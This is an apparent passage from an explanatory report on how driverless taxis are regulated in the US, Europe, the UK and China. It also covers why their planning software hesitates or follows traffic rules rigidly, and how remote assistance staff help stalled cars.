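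For a privately owned car, a recall often means a letter and a trip to the dealer. A driverless taxi operator owns or controls its cars, so it can install new software across the fleet and may have done so before it files the recall. The filing then mainly puts the flaw and the remedy on public record. It does not automatically take the cars off the road.

NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether a recall covered enough vehicles and fixed the problem. This matters more for driving behaviour than for a cracked bolt, because engineers can inspect a new bolt, but a software change may fix the cases that prompted it and miss similar ones.

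The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a case that shows how broad the idea of a defect has become. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. A tiny rounding discrepancy had caused the system to register a loss of position and shut down less than three seconds before the impact. Pony.ai recalled three vehicles, and NHTSA accepted the company's correction to the code.

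The other case concerned Cruise, whose cars braked hard at the wrong moments and got hit from behind. NHTSA closed its investigation in August 2024 after Cruise filed a software recall. So a car can be legally defective because it brakes too readily, even if the driver behind runs into it.

### California's two permits

A driverless taxi company in California needs approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers for hire, decides whether the company may carry the public and charge fares. The company needs the DMV's permit before the CPUC will let it sell rides.

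California cities have little say in whether driverless taxis operate on their streets. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city, citing emergency calls about erratic driving and cars blocking traffic. The commission approved the service that August. Under the DMV's rules, a company has to tell local authorities where and when its cars will run, but it doesn't need their consent.

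The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Developers of ordinary-sized cars must now complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply to launch (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). These miles show that a company has some experience, but they are too few to show much about its crash rate. At the Michigan rate of three crashes per million miles, an average human driver would have 0.15 crashes per 50,000 miles on average, and about an 86% chance of driving that far without one.

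California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a safety case, which the old rules did not. The company must describe it in full, covering faults, the system's limits when it is working properly, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. To get approval, the company must have done enough testing to satisfy the DMV that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The industry already uses this standard, but here a public body judges whether the company has met it. The company still runs the tests, and the rules set no maximum crash rate.

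The company also certifies that its software will obey traffic law, except where breaking it makes people safer. The scope of this exception affects how rigidly the software drives. It would cover swerving over a solid line to avoid a cyclist, but probably not crossing it to get around a parked delivery van.

An operator needs fresh approval to enter a new area, use a new type of road, add a vehicle model, extend its hours or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph. It generally has to drive another 25,000 test miles for such a change. These changes don't include new versions of the driving software, so the software on the road can become very different from the version the department examined.

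### What California can do after launch

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars caused a series of disruptions in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now impose such a cut itself, restrict the areas, road types or weather conditions in which the cars may operate, reduce their operating hours, or require an employee in the car.

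The company normally gets 30 days' written notice of a restriction. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, the restriction applies at once and stays in place while the company waits for a hearing. To have it lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV's freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 was a restriction of this type. The department can also immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their ADS. It receives a copy of every defect report on the day the company files it with NHTSA.

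Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's documents or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent because the driving looked dangerous. The DMV can then demand video and sensor data.

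The notice carries no set penalty. The Assembly's background paper contrasts this with an ordinary ticket, which costs the driver money and can eventually lead to the loss of their licence. It also says nobody has made clear what the DMV will do with the notices. In practice, they are probably most useful as a record of driving that didn't lead to a crash.

Operators must also file quarterly reports of what the DMV calls vehicle immobilizations, which are close to what this field calls strandings. An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until people retrieve it or a human drives it, at the scene or remotely. For each one, operators must report how long the car stood there, what staff did to move it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. Before this requirement, according to the Assembly paper, the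 DMV knew of such events only through news reports and social media.

The definition counts a stopped car only if it has to be retrieved, so it leaves out one that blocks a lane for five minutes, gets an answer from remote assistance and drives off. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Many of those stops would presumably not count, since cars that resumed their trips on their own did not need retrieving.

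Regulators pay even less attention to hard braking after launch. During testing, companies must report when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. This requirement doesn't apply to cars in commercial service, so the DMV stops collecting this evidence of overcautious braking when the fleet, and the number of drivers following behind, starts to grow.

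California's other requirements are stricter than the federal ones. Operators must report total miles every quarter, so that crash rates can be calculated. They must keep sending crash reports to California even if NHTSA cancels its order. Since July they have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of receiving an official's electronic message.

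### Texas

Texas long let driverless cars operate with hardly any special permission, and a 2017 state law stops its cities from making their own rules. Under a law passed in 2025, commercial operators have needed state authorization since May 2026. Each operator certifies that its cars can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and that they are insured and meet federal standards. It also files a plan for first responders.

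Texas requires no minimum test mileage and no safety case, so a company can start carrying passengers there much sooner than in California. This helps explain why Tesla launched in Austin. The state can suspend an authorization if the cars endanger the public, but it has to rely heavily on companies to judge their own readiness correctly.

### Approval before sale in Europe

European countries use type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle design before the maker can sell it. The EU extended this to driverless vehicles in 2022 with Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer submits its safety analysis, an authority audits its safety management, and technical inspectors test the vehicle on tracks and roads. As adopted, the regulation allows up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Approval covers the vehicle, but member states still decide whether and where a taxi service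 may run.

Unusually, the regulation includes an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target from driving alone, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 20 mph, that is 600 million miles, more than twice the distance Waymo had driven without a driver by June 2026. An approval authority therefore has to rely on simulation and argument to judge whether a fleet meets the target.

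On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The forum passed two versions because its members regulate vehicles differently. Countries that use type approval can apply the UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and recognise each other's approvals. The parallel Global Technical Regulation suits countries such as the United States, which would have to write it into their own rules before it became binding.

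Both UN regulations are based on a safety case. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, combine simulation with track and road tests, and keep monitoring the cars after launch, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not set a single pass mark. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport, welcomed the adoption but called it a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". UN regulations take effect six months after the UN formally notifies its members, so Regulation 185 should apply from early 2027.

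### The British standard

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. British courts use nearly the same phrase to decide whether someone has driven carelessly. This standard is stricter than matching the average human crash rate. The Act also allows an acceptably low risk of traffic offences, which leaves some room for a car that occasionally has to break a traffic rule.

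A company will be legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and regulators will be able to fine that company or restrict its cars. Independent inspectors will investigate serious incidents to find causes rather than assign blame, much as air accident investigators do. The government expects the full system to start in the second half of 2027. In the meantime, it has brought forward a permit scheme for pilot passenger services, which it plans to open from spring 2026. A service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local licensing authority, such as Transport for London, whereas San Francisco had no such veto.

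### Chinese city permits

In China, companies get permission to run driverless taxis mainly from city governments. A company typically starts with a safety operator in the driving seat, then moves that person to the passenger seat or a remote centre, and only later gets permission to run cars with no staff aboard and charge fares. Approval at each stage covers named districts and a set number of vehicles. Shenzhen, Wuhan and Beijing have passed their own regulations, so the same car may need an employee aboard in one city but not in another.

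China's 2023 national guidelines allow fully driverless taxis to rely on remote safety staff if the city agrees, with at least one staff member for every three cars. The central government has also been preparing a mandatory safety standard for automated driving. China's staged permits resemble California's, but Chinese cities can control fleet size from the start, whereas the California DMV's power to cut fleets is mainly for responding to problems.

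### Would approval in advance catch more?

Supporters of pre-launch approval point out that under a recall system, the public discovers the flaws. A learner who cannot cope with a school bus fails the driving test, but the same weakness in a driverless fleet can affect thousands of cars at once. Many of the problems that worry NHTSA were also foreseeable. Claims Journal lists construction zones, school buses and emergency scenes, all of which appear in an ordinary driver's handbook. Companies currently design and assess their own tests, but an outside examiner could have staged these situations before launch.

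Defenders of reporting and recall reply that an approval covers one software release, which may be changed within weeks, and that some failures appear only after millions of miles. Waymo knows its system far better than any regulator, yet its own scenario library still had a large gap. A regulator's smaller staff would mostly be reviewing the company's own evidence. Delaying approval would also mean more crashes if the cars crash less often than human drivers.

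California's experience partly supports sceptics of pre-launch approval. Waymo had state approval, yet the DMV later barred it from freeways. But Waymo got its original permit under the 2018 rules, which relied largely on the company's own certifications and required no safety case. Its record is therefore evidence against approval based on paperwork more than against an independent driving test. Comparing California's record with Texas's wouldn't settle whether pre-launch approval works either, because Waymo runs much the same technology in both states.

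An independent test of ordinary driving skills would probably have caught some of these failures. The case for adding one before launch looks strong, especially if the regulator repeats it after major software changes. The test would help much less with a city-wide power cut, when the problem is that hundreds of cars need help at once. To handle that, regulators need limits on fleet size and prompt reports of stopped cars, including those that eventually drive away.

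## Why driverless cars hesitate or follow rules too rigidly

A driverless car with good sensors may still let usable gaps go by at a junction because its software misjudges what other people are about to do, or keeps a margin against very rare events. Its developers may also have sound commercial reasons for preferring a long delay to a tiny risk of a crash. These causes need different remedies, and several can contribute to a single hesitant left turn.

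### The freezing robot problem

Some of the most useful research on hesitation is on small wheeled robots in crowds. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot problem", in which the planner rates every way forward as unsafe once a scene becomes complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless manoeuvres, even though a person could walk through.

The obvious explanation for this hesitation is that predictions become less certain the further ahead the software plans. Suppose it assumes that a pedestrian will keep walking at her current speed, but its estimate of that speed could be off by half a metre per second either way. Her predicted position could then be off by half a metre after one second and by two metres after four. She might also change direction, which adds to the uncertainty. Software that plans several seconds ahead therefore has to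 avoid a growing region around each person, and in a crowd these regions soon merge and block the car's path.

Predicting each person's path more accurately is not enough to fix this. Several research groups tried it, some by building more detailed models of how people walk and others by capping the uncertainty in the calculation. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that even with exact knowledge of everyone's path, a robot would still freeze or take a long detour in some very ordinary situations. For example, when a group of people walks shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, their predicted paths leave no space, so it tries to go all the way round them. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

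These predictions leave out how people make room for each other. When two pedestrians meet on a narrow pavement, each turns a shoulder, partly because the other does. Software that predicts everyone else's movements before planning its own treats people as moving obstacles that will not react. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists runaway uncertainty as one cause of freezing, but accepts the argument that perfect prediction of individuals would not cure the problem. The deeper cause is that the software does not account for cooperation.

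The remedy is to predict everyone's path jointly, including the robot's own. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, describe how to do this. In simplified form:

probability of a set of paths ∝ (probability of each path on its own, multiplied together) × (a factor that shrinks when two paths come too close)

The software draws a likely path for each nearby person and one for the robot. It then weights the set of paths, giving it a much lower weight if any two paths come very close together at the same moment. After many draws, it picks the most probable set, moves the robot one step along its path in that set, and starts again with fresh observations. A set in which a pedestrian drifts left while the robot drifts right gets a high weight, so the robot moves forward based on a prediction that the pedestrian will also move aside.

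Trautman and his co-workers tested the method in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime, completing 488 runs in about three months. The robot had to cross six metres of floor among diners whose movements were unscripted. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version of the joint method performed about as well as a human operator steering the robot remotely. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre. These results are fairly strong evidence for using the joint method for robots in crowds, although an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run and probably affected how people moved.

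The lesson applies only partly to cars. A driver merging into dense traffic relies on someone slowing down to make room, and a planner that rules this out has to wait for a gap to open on its own. But a car at 30 mph can't stop almost at once if others fail to give way, as a robot at walking pace can. Autoware's crashes in simulated roundabouts show the danger. A car that counts on cooperation therefore needs an estimate of how likely other drivers are to give way, and a safe fallback if they don't.

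### Margins for the worst case

Engineers can require a driverless car to stay safe whatever other drivers do, within stated limits, instead of estimating what those drivers will probably do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, took this approach in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), states five common-sense rules mathematically. The first is that a driver should not hit someone from behind.

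For the following distance, RSS assumes an unlucky sequence of events. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes less hard than the one in front. The gap has to be long enough that they still don't touch:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates at no more than a, and then it brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

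Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, about 34 mph. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s before it starts to brake, then needs another 32 metres to stop. The front car stops in about 14 metres, so the gap has to be about 26 metres, or 1.7 seconds of driving at the initial speed.

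That is close to what people do on average. A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds, which leaves a gap of about 1.6 seconds after allowing for the length of the car. Many drivers follow much more closely, though. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of Waymo's published driving data by Hu and colleagues, which found that the automated cars kept significantly longer gaps than human drivers did.

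Most of the 26 metres comes from assuming that the car in front can brake twice as hard as the car behind. If both braked at 8 m/s², the required gap would be less than 10 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would be almost 40 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very high limit for the front car's braking covers more of what could happen but leads to extremely defensive driving. With no limit, the car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were parked. They want regulators to set reasonable values so that all drivers can make the same assumptions.

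A gap that seems reasonable in theory may also grow in practice. In the single-lane version of RSS, a car whose gap falls below the minimum must, once its response time is over, brake at b_min or harder until the gap is long enough again. In the example, b_min is 4 m/s², which is enough to slide a phone off the seat. A planner designed to spare passengers such braking will keep the gap well above the minimum, and other drivers will cut into the space.

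RSS works out the required response to each road user separately and then applies the most restrictive one. This keeps the mathematical proof manageable, but it means that the car's speed on a crowded street depends on whichever road user seems to require the most caution. Suppose 20 people and vehicles are nearby, and at any moment the software has a 5% chance of wrongly treating each of them as a threat. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is slowing the car unnecessarily.

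Another of the five rules requires care where visibility is limited. If a car passing a parked van would have only 5 metres to stop for a child stepping out from behind it, then with the same response time and braking of 4 m/s², it could drive at no more than 4.6 m/s, or about 10 mph. Most people pass parked vans faster than that, on the assumption that no child will step out, which is nearly always correct.

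Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also give an example of excessive caution. A car with a rule never to affect anyone else could change lanes only into a gap so long that no driver behind had to slow down, and it would block traffic while it waited for one.

### Waiting for a gap

W. F. Adams published a formula in 1936 that shows how quickly such waits grow:

mean wait = (e^(qT) − 1 − qT) / q

In this formula, q is the number of cars passing each second and T is the gap required, in seconds. It assumes that cars arrive at random and that the waiting driver's requirement never changes. At 720 cars an hour, q is 0.2, and the results are:

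| Required gap | Chance that any one gap is long enough | Gaps rejected on average | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 30% | 2.3 | 6 seconds |
| 9 seconds | 17% | 5.0 | 16 seconds |
| 12 seconds | 9% | 10.0 | 38 seconds |

Doubling the required gap makes the wait nearly seven times as long, because the car rejects more gaps, and longer ones. Heavier traffic makes the effect worse. At 1,080 cars an hour, the same three requirements give average waits of 11, 37 and 107 seconds. A margin that causes no trouble on a quiet test route can therefore cause long waits in rush hour.

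Engineers could arrive at such a margin by adding several smaller ones. Suppose a left turn takes five seconds and a good driver would want a six-second gap. The engineers add a second because the sensors may misjudge the oncoming car's speed, another in case that car accelerates, and a third in case a pedestrian steps onto the crossing and forces the turning car to slow down. Each addition is sensible, but together they raise the required gap to nine seconds and nearly triple the wait.

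Human drivers don't wait as long as the formula predicts, because they accept shorter gaps as they lose patience, and they edge forward until somebody lets them in. A driverless car with a fixed minimum gap probably fits Adams's assumptions better than a human driver does.

In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, complained about Waymo's hesitant left turns at a junction near its office, and several said they hated the cars. In *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (Robohub, 2018), the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton blamed timid driving rather than poor sensors, since Waymo's long-range lidar could see 200 metres or more. An oncoming car at 45 mph covers 200 metres in about ten seconds, so the lidar could confirm a nine-second gap but perhaps not a twelve-second one. Templeton was probably right about ordinary turns, but a car that requires a long enough gap can need to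 see farther than its sensors allow. Waymo has since made its cars more assertive.

### Who pays for a crash and who pays for a delay

People blame the operator when a driverless car turns left and hits someone, but if the car waits another ten seconds, the people delayed are mostly strangers in the queue behind, who each lose too little time to complain.

As an invented example, suppose ten seconds of anyone's time is worth 5 cents and a crash would cost the operator $500,000. An operator that counts only its own passenger's delay should let the car turn when the chance of a crash is below 1 in 10 million. If it also counted the four drivers waiting behind, the threshold would be 1 in 2 million. The operator's car will therefore reject some gaps that would be worth taking if everyone's time counted.

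After a crash, an operator may not only owe damages but also find that a regulator restricts its entire fleet, whereas a taxi driver who misjudges a turn puts one licence at risk. Templeton thought that developers' instinct to avoid early crashes had become stronger after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues guessed that society would want driverless cars to cause a thousand times fewer deaths per hour than human drivers. A developer who believes this will accept a great deal of delay.

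RSS aims to keep the car from ever causing a crash, not from ever being in one, since no driver can always avoid being hit by others. That goal is reasonable, but it can understate the harm of needless braking. When a car brakes for no reason and the vehicle behind runs into it, people usually blame the driver behind, even though a better driver in front would have prevented the crash. NHTSA's handling of Cruise's hard-braking cars shows that regulators don't always accept that reasoning.

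Delay costs the operator money, because slow trips drive away customers and reduce the number of fares each car can earn in a day. Waymo checks for impeded progress before each release. But an operator will probably fix the delays that its passengers notice before those that only other drivers notice, because passengers can switch to another service, while drivers stuck behind its cars can't put the same pressure on the company.

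Templeton saw two ways out of the trade-off between timid driving and crash risk. Other drivers could learn to live with timid cars, or the public could accept a slightly higher crash risk that was still lower than that of human drivers. This is roughly right for any one version of the software. But better prediction can reduce both timidity and crash risk, because a car that can tell which oncoming driver is slowing down can safely take more gaps.

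### Rules without the exceptions

Engineers can build a traffic rule into a planner as a hard limit or as a penalty. With a hard limit, the software rejects every manoeuvre that breaks the rule. With a penalty, it can still choose such a manoeuvre if the alternatives are bad enough. For example, a car stuck behind a delivery van must wait, however long that takes, if its software has a hard limit on crossing the solid line. If the penalty for crossing the line equals the penalty for a minute of delay, the car will pass once it expects to wait longer than a minute and the oncoming side is clear.

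This helps only if the software can tell how long the wait will be. A van with its hazard lights on and nobody in the driving seat will probably stay where it is. But a stopped van could also be the last vehicle in a queue for a red light round the bend, and a car that pulls out to pass it would face oncoming traffic with no room to pull back in. People judge this from small clues, such as an open rear door or a man carrying a parcel. Developers have to teach the software to recognise each exception and then test it, so they have a reason to leave the rare ones until last.

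The law also gives companies a reason to make their cars drive rigidly. If a driverless car crosses a solid line to get past a van, its cameras record the offence, whereas a human driver usually leaves no record. If engineers wrote that exception into the software, the company has in effect approved it for every car in the fleet. In California, the company has also certified that its cars will obey traffic law, with an exception only for safety.

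A car that follows the written rules perfectly may still confuse people, because many drivers use different ones. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 50 licensed drivers from New York City how they decide who should go first. Who arrived first was mentioned by 46 drivers, which way the other vehicle was turning by 36, and its speed by 30. Only four mentioned the formal rule that, when two cars arrive together, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. Most believed that priority depends on which way a vehicle is turning. A car that applies the official rule among these drivers will sometimes wait for another driver who is waiting for it, and sometimes set off when the other driver expects it to stop.

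Templeton wanted to go much further than adding exceptions. He proposed replacing most of the traffic code for driverless cars with a general duty to drive safely without unfairly impeding others, and he thought it unwise to hold them to the speed limit. This would resolve the case of the delivery van, but police officers and courts would have far fewer specific rules to check a car's driving against, and pedestrians would lose fixed rules that help them predict what a car will do.

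### When people learn that the car will yield

Caution can also change how other people behave. Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) uses game theory to explain this, comparing crossing the road to a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both do badly if neither does. Pedestrians usually hold back from stepping in front of a human driver, who may be distracted or unwilling to stop. If they know that a car will always see them and stop, they have less reason to wait. Millard-Ball expected that people would cross more freely, which would slow driverless cars in busy districts.

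Better sensors and extra caution both make this problem worse, because they make the car yield more dependably. Each person who steps out uses up a gap that the car could have taken, which lengthens the waits in Adams's formula.

The evidence that drivers exploit automated cars is mixed. Rahmani and his co-authors at Delft University of Technology review several experiments. In the Netherlands, Soni and colleagues tested a car that other drivers took to be automated but a hidden person controlled, and found that drivers could take advantage of it by merging abruptly in front. Ma and Zhang saw more aggressive driving only among people whose style was already aggressive or moderate. Zhao and colleagues found that only drivers who trusted the technology followed such cars more closely. Jiao and colleagues doubt that the shorter following distances in recorded data show a change in behaviour,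 since the cars' own sensors may give a biased picture of the surrounding traffic. Some drivers probably exploit cautious cars, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

### How people drive around cautious cars

Rahmani and colleagues studied what happens at junctions where every approach has a stop sign, so that drivers have to work out the order among themselves. They used about 570 hours of Waymo's data from six American cities and over 1,000 hours from Lyft, which tested automated cars in Palo Alto before selling its self-driving unit in 2021. From these they extracted 2,609 encounters in which two vehicles were on crossing or merging paths and at least one changed speed noticeably. They then measured the time between the first vehicle leaving the shared point and the second one reaching it. The averages, in seconds, were:

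| Order of vehicles | Waymo data, crossing | Waymo data, merging | Lyft data, crossing | Lyft data, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then human | 4.08 | 3.97 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| Human, then automated | 5.33 | 4.73 | 7.35 | 7.08 |
| Automated, then human | 3.83 | 3.43 | 3.85 | 3.33 |

When paths crossed, Waymo's cars left a time gap 31% longer than a human driver would, and Lyft's left one 57% longer. The true difference may be larger, because the study excluded gaps of ten seconds or more. It had raised this limit from the five seconds used in earlier work because automated cars often waited longer.

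The researchers also calculated how hard the second vehicle would have had to brake to stop before the shared point. They calculated this at each moment as v²/2d, where v is the vehicle's speed and d its distance from the point, and recorded the highest value. The average was 0.69 m/s² for people crossing behind a Waymo car and 0.53 for people crossing behind another human. With Lyft's cars, it was 0.88 against 0.61. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that people slowed down late because they were unsure whether the automated car would go. That is plausible, but all of these figures are for gentle braking, far below California's reporting threshold of 5 m/s². The data contain no crashes and are evidence of mild surprise at most, so the group's warning about unsafe situations goes beyond its measurements.

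Lyft's more cautious cars seem to have encouraged human drivers to push ahead more than Waymo's did. The researchers tracked which vehicle was on course to arrive first at each moment of the approach. Human drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car had more often been on course to arrive second, which suggests that they sped up or refused to slow down. With Waymo's cars, the pattern was close to the one seen when the automated car went first. Lyft's cars also had to be ready to brake harder when they went second, at an average of 0.65 m/s² compared with 0.39 m/s² for Waymo's. Palo Alto drivers may differ from those elsewhere, and pairs of human drivers there did leave gaps about half a second longer, but that difference is too small to explain Lyft's much longer gaps.

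Yang and colleagues studied the same question in a controlled experiment. Fifty people in a virtual-reality driving simulator each met an automated car at four kinds of junction without traffic lights. The car behaved in one of three ways. An adaptive version used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide whether to yield. A yielding version slowed down and crept towards the junction at a constant low speed, and a third version never yielded. Each participant completed 12 trials and rated their hesitance, relaxation and stress. The researchers analysed the 544 trials in which the participant noticed the automated car.

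The yielding car made people significantly more hesitant than the adaptive car or the car that never yielded, by about 0.4 points on the rating scale. Those two scored almost the same. A more forceful car's intentions are therefore easier to read, but the car that never yielded caused the most stress, and 20 participants described it as aggressive. The adaptive car caused the least stress.

Participants' comments help explain the result for the yielding car. One participant couldn't tell whether it would creep through the junction or wait. Another recalled meeting Waymo cars on San Francisco's hills, where both vehicles would stop for up to 30 seconds until the human went first. The experiment is better evidence against ambiguous movement than against yielding, because a car that stopped fully and early might have confused people less. It also relied on self-reported feelings in a simulator,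 and the participants were 27 years old on average.

### What learned planners change

By 2025 and 2026, developers such as Tesla and Wayve had handed most of the planning to neural networks trained largely on recorded driving. Engineers don't have to choose a nine-second gap for such a planner, because the network learns typical human gaps from examples, along with habits such as edging forward. Because the recordings show people reacting to one another, it can also learn some cooperation without an explicit joint model. It can learn that drivers go round delivery vans, too. The adaptive car in the study by Yang and colleagues is a small-scale example. Its network only decided whether to yield or go, while a conventional formula controlled its speed, and people still found the car the least stressful to deal with.

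Developers who train a network on recordings still have to decide how much weight to give a delay relative to a crash. They choose which drivers the network should imitate, and if they refine it with rewards and penalties, they have to assign a value to each outcome. An operator with a lot to lose from a crash will presumably set those values much as before.

A developer may also want a separate check on a neural network whose reasoning nobody can inspect. RSS can provide one because it applies however the software produces a manoeuvre. If the network's output would put the car 15 metres behind the vehicle ahead and RSS requires 26, the car drops back. Its passengers and the drivers behind then experience a worst-case following distance, even though the network learned the distance human drivers keep.

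Learning by imitation can cause its own kind of freezing. A car waiting at a red light records hundreds of consecutive video frames in which the correct action is to stay still. A network trained on these frames can learn to keep the car still simply because it is already still, and may then fail to move off when the way is clear. Researchers call this the inertia problem. Unusual exceptions to the rules are hard to learn because the recordings contain few examples of them. The recordings also include human offences that the operator doesn't want its cars to copy, and filtering these out can remove the useful exceptions too.

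Recordings of human drivers don't show pedestrians stepping into the road because the approaching car is driverless. A network trained on these recordings may predict that a pedestrian will wait when she has learned that she doesn't need to. The operator can record such encounters only by putting driverless cars on the road, and how pedestrians behave in them will depend on how cautious those cars already are.

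## When the car stops and waits for help

A car that hesitates at a junction usually gets moving again on its own. Sometimes waiting doesn't help, because a closure has blocked the planned route or a sensor has failed. The car then depends on its fallback software, on staff who may be thousands of miles away, and occasionally on a tow truck.

### From a question to a tow truck

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American developers how their remote assistance works. Interiano (2026) replied for the truck developer Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, while Waymo, Tesla and Zoox wrote about their taxis.

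Most requests start while the car is still driving. Waymo's software sends one when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could confidently continue without it. The simplest requests are about whether a passenger is still in the car or has left it dirty. Harder ones are for a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving while it waits for an answer, and Waymo said in its letter to Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. A request therefore delays the car only if it is still unresolved when the car reaches the place where it needs the answer.

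When an agent suggests a path, the software checks it against sensor data and can refuse it or wait. Waymo gives the example of a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. But the check can miss errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that federal investigators found a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

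After a fault, a collision or a lost connection, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition. Where it can stop depends on what still works. A car that has only lost contact with remote staff can drive on until it finds a parking space, while one whose sensors no longer work properly may have to stop within the stretch of road it has already checked. Waymo designs its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not an agent confirms it. If there is nowhere to pull over, as can happen on a narrow street with cars parked along both kerbs, the car stops in its lane.

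Remote staff can do little about a car that has stopped in a bad place. If a Waymo car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used this option outside training. Tesla gives its staff more power. They can nudge the car forwards or backwards, reboot its systems and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. Remote driving can clear a lane without waiting for a crew, but it needs a good connection, and the driver's mistakes directly affect how the car moves. Tesla therefore lets staff take control only when the car is stopped or almost stopped.

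If none of this works, or the battery is flat, somebody has to fetch the car. At Waymo, a team of senior agents in the United States coordinates towing and talks to the police and fire services. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, said his firefighters can phone Waymo and ask for a remote agent to move a stalled car, but they can't always get through. Sometimes the agent can't move it either, and the firefighters have to do it themselves.

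### Who answers, and how quickly

The companies differ in how much control they give remote staff and where those people work:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Give advice; prompt a 2 mph move onto the shoulder | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad (medians) |
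| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Ann Arbor | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give advice | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given |

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The company says agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, but it doesn't give the longest time, which matters more in an emergency.

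All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that requests per mile had fallen considerably. Waymo's other figures give only a loose upper limit on the rate. Its fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If all 70 agents answered a question every 30 seconds, they would handle about one question for every three miles driven. The real rate is presumably much lower, but the letters don't show by how much.

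Markey's staff emphasized signal delays, citing research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That concern is fair for Tesla, whose staff sometimes drive its cars remotely. But a quarter of a second hardly matters when staff only advise a car that does its own braking. The delay that has caused trouble on the road is the wait for an available agent, which can last many minutes.

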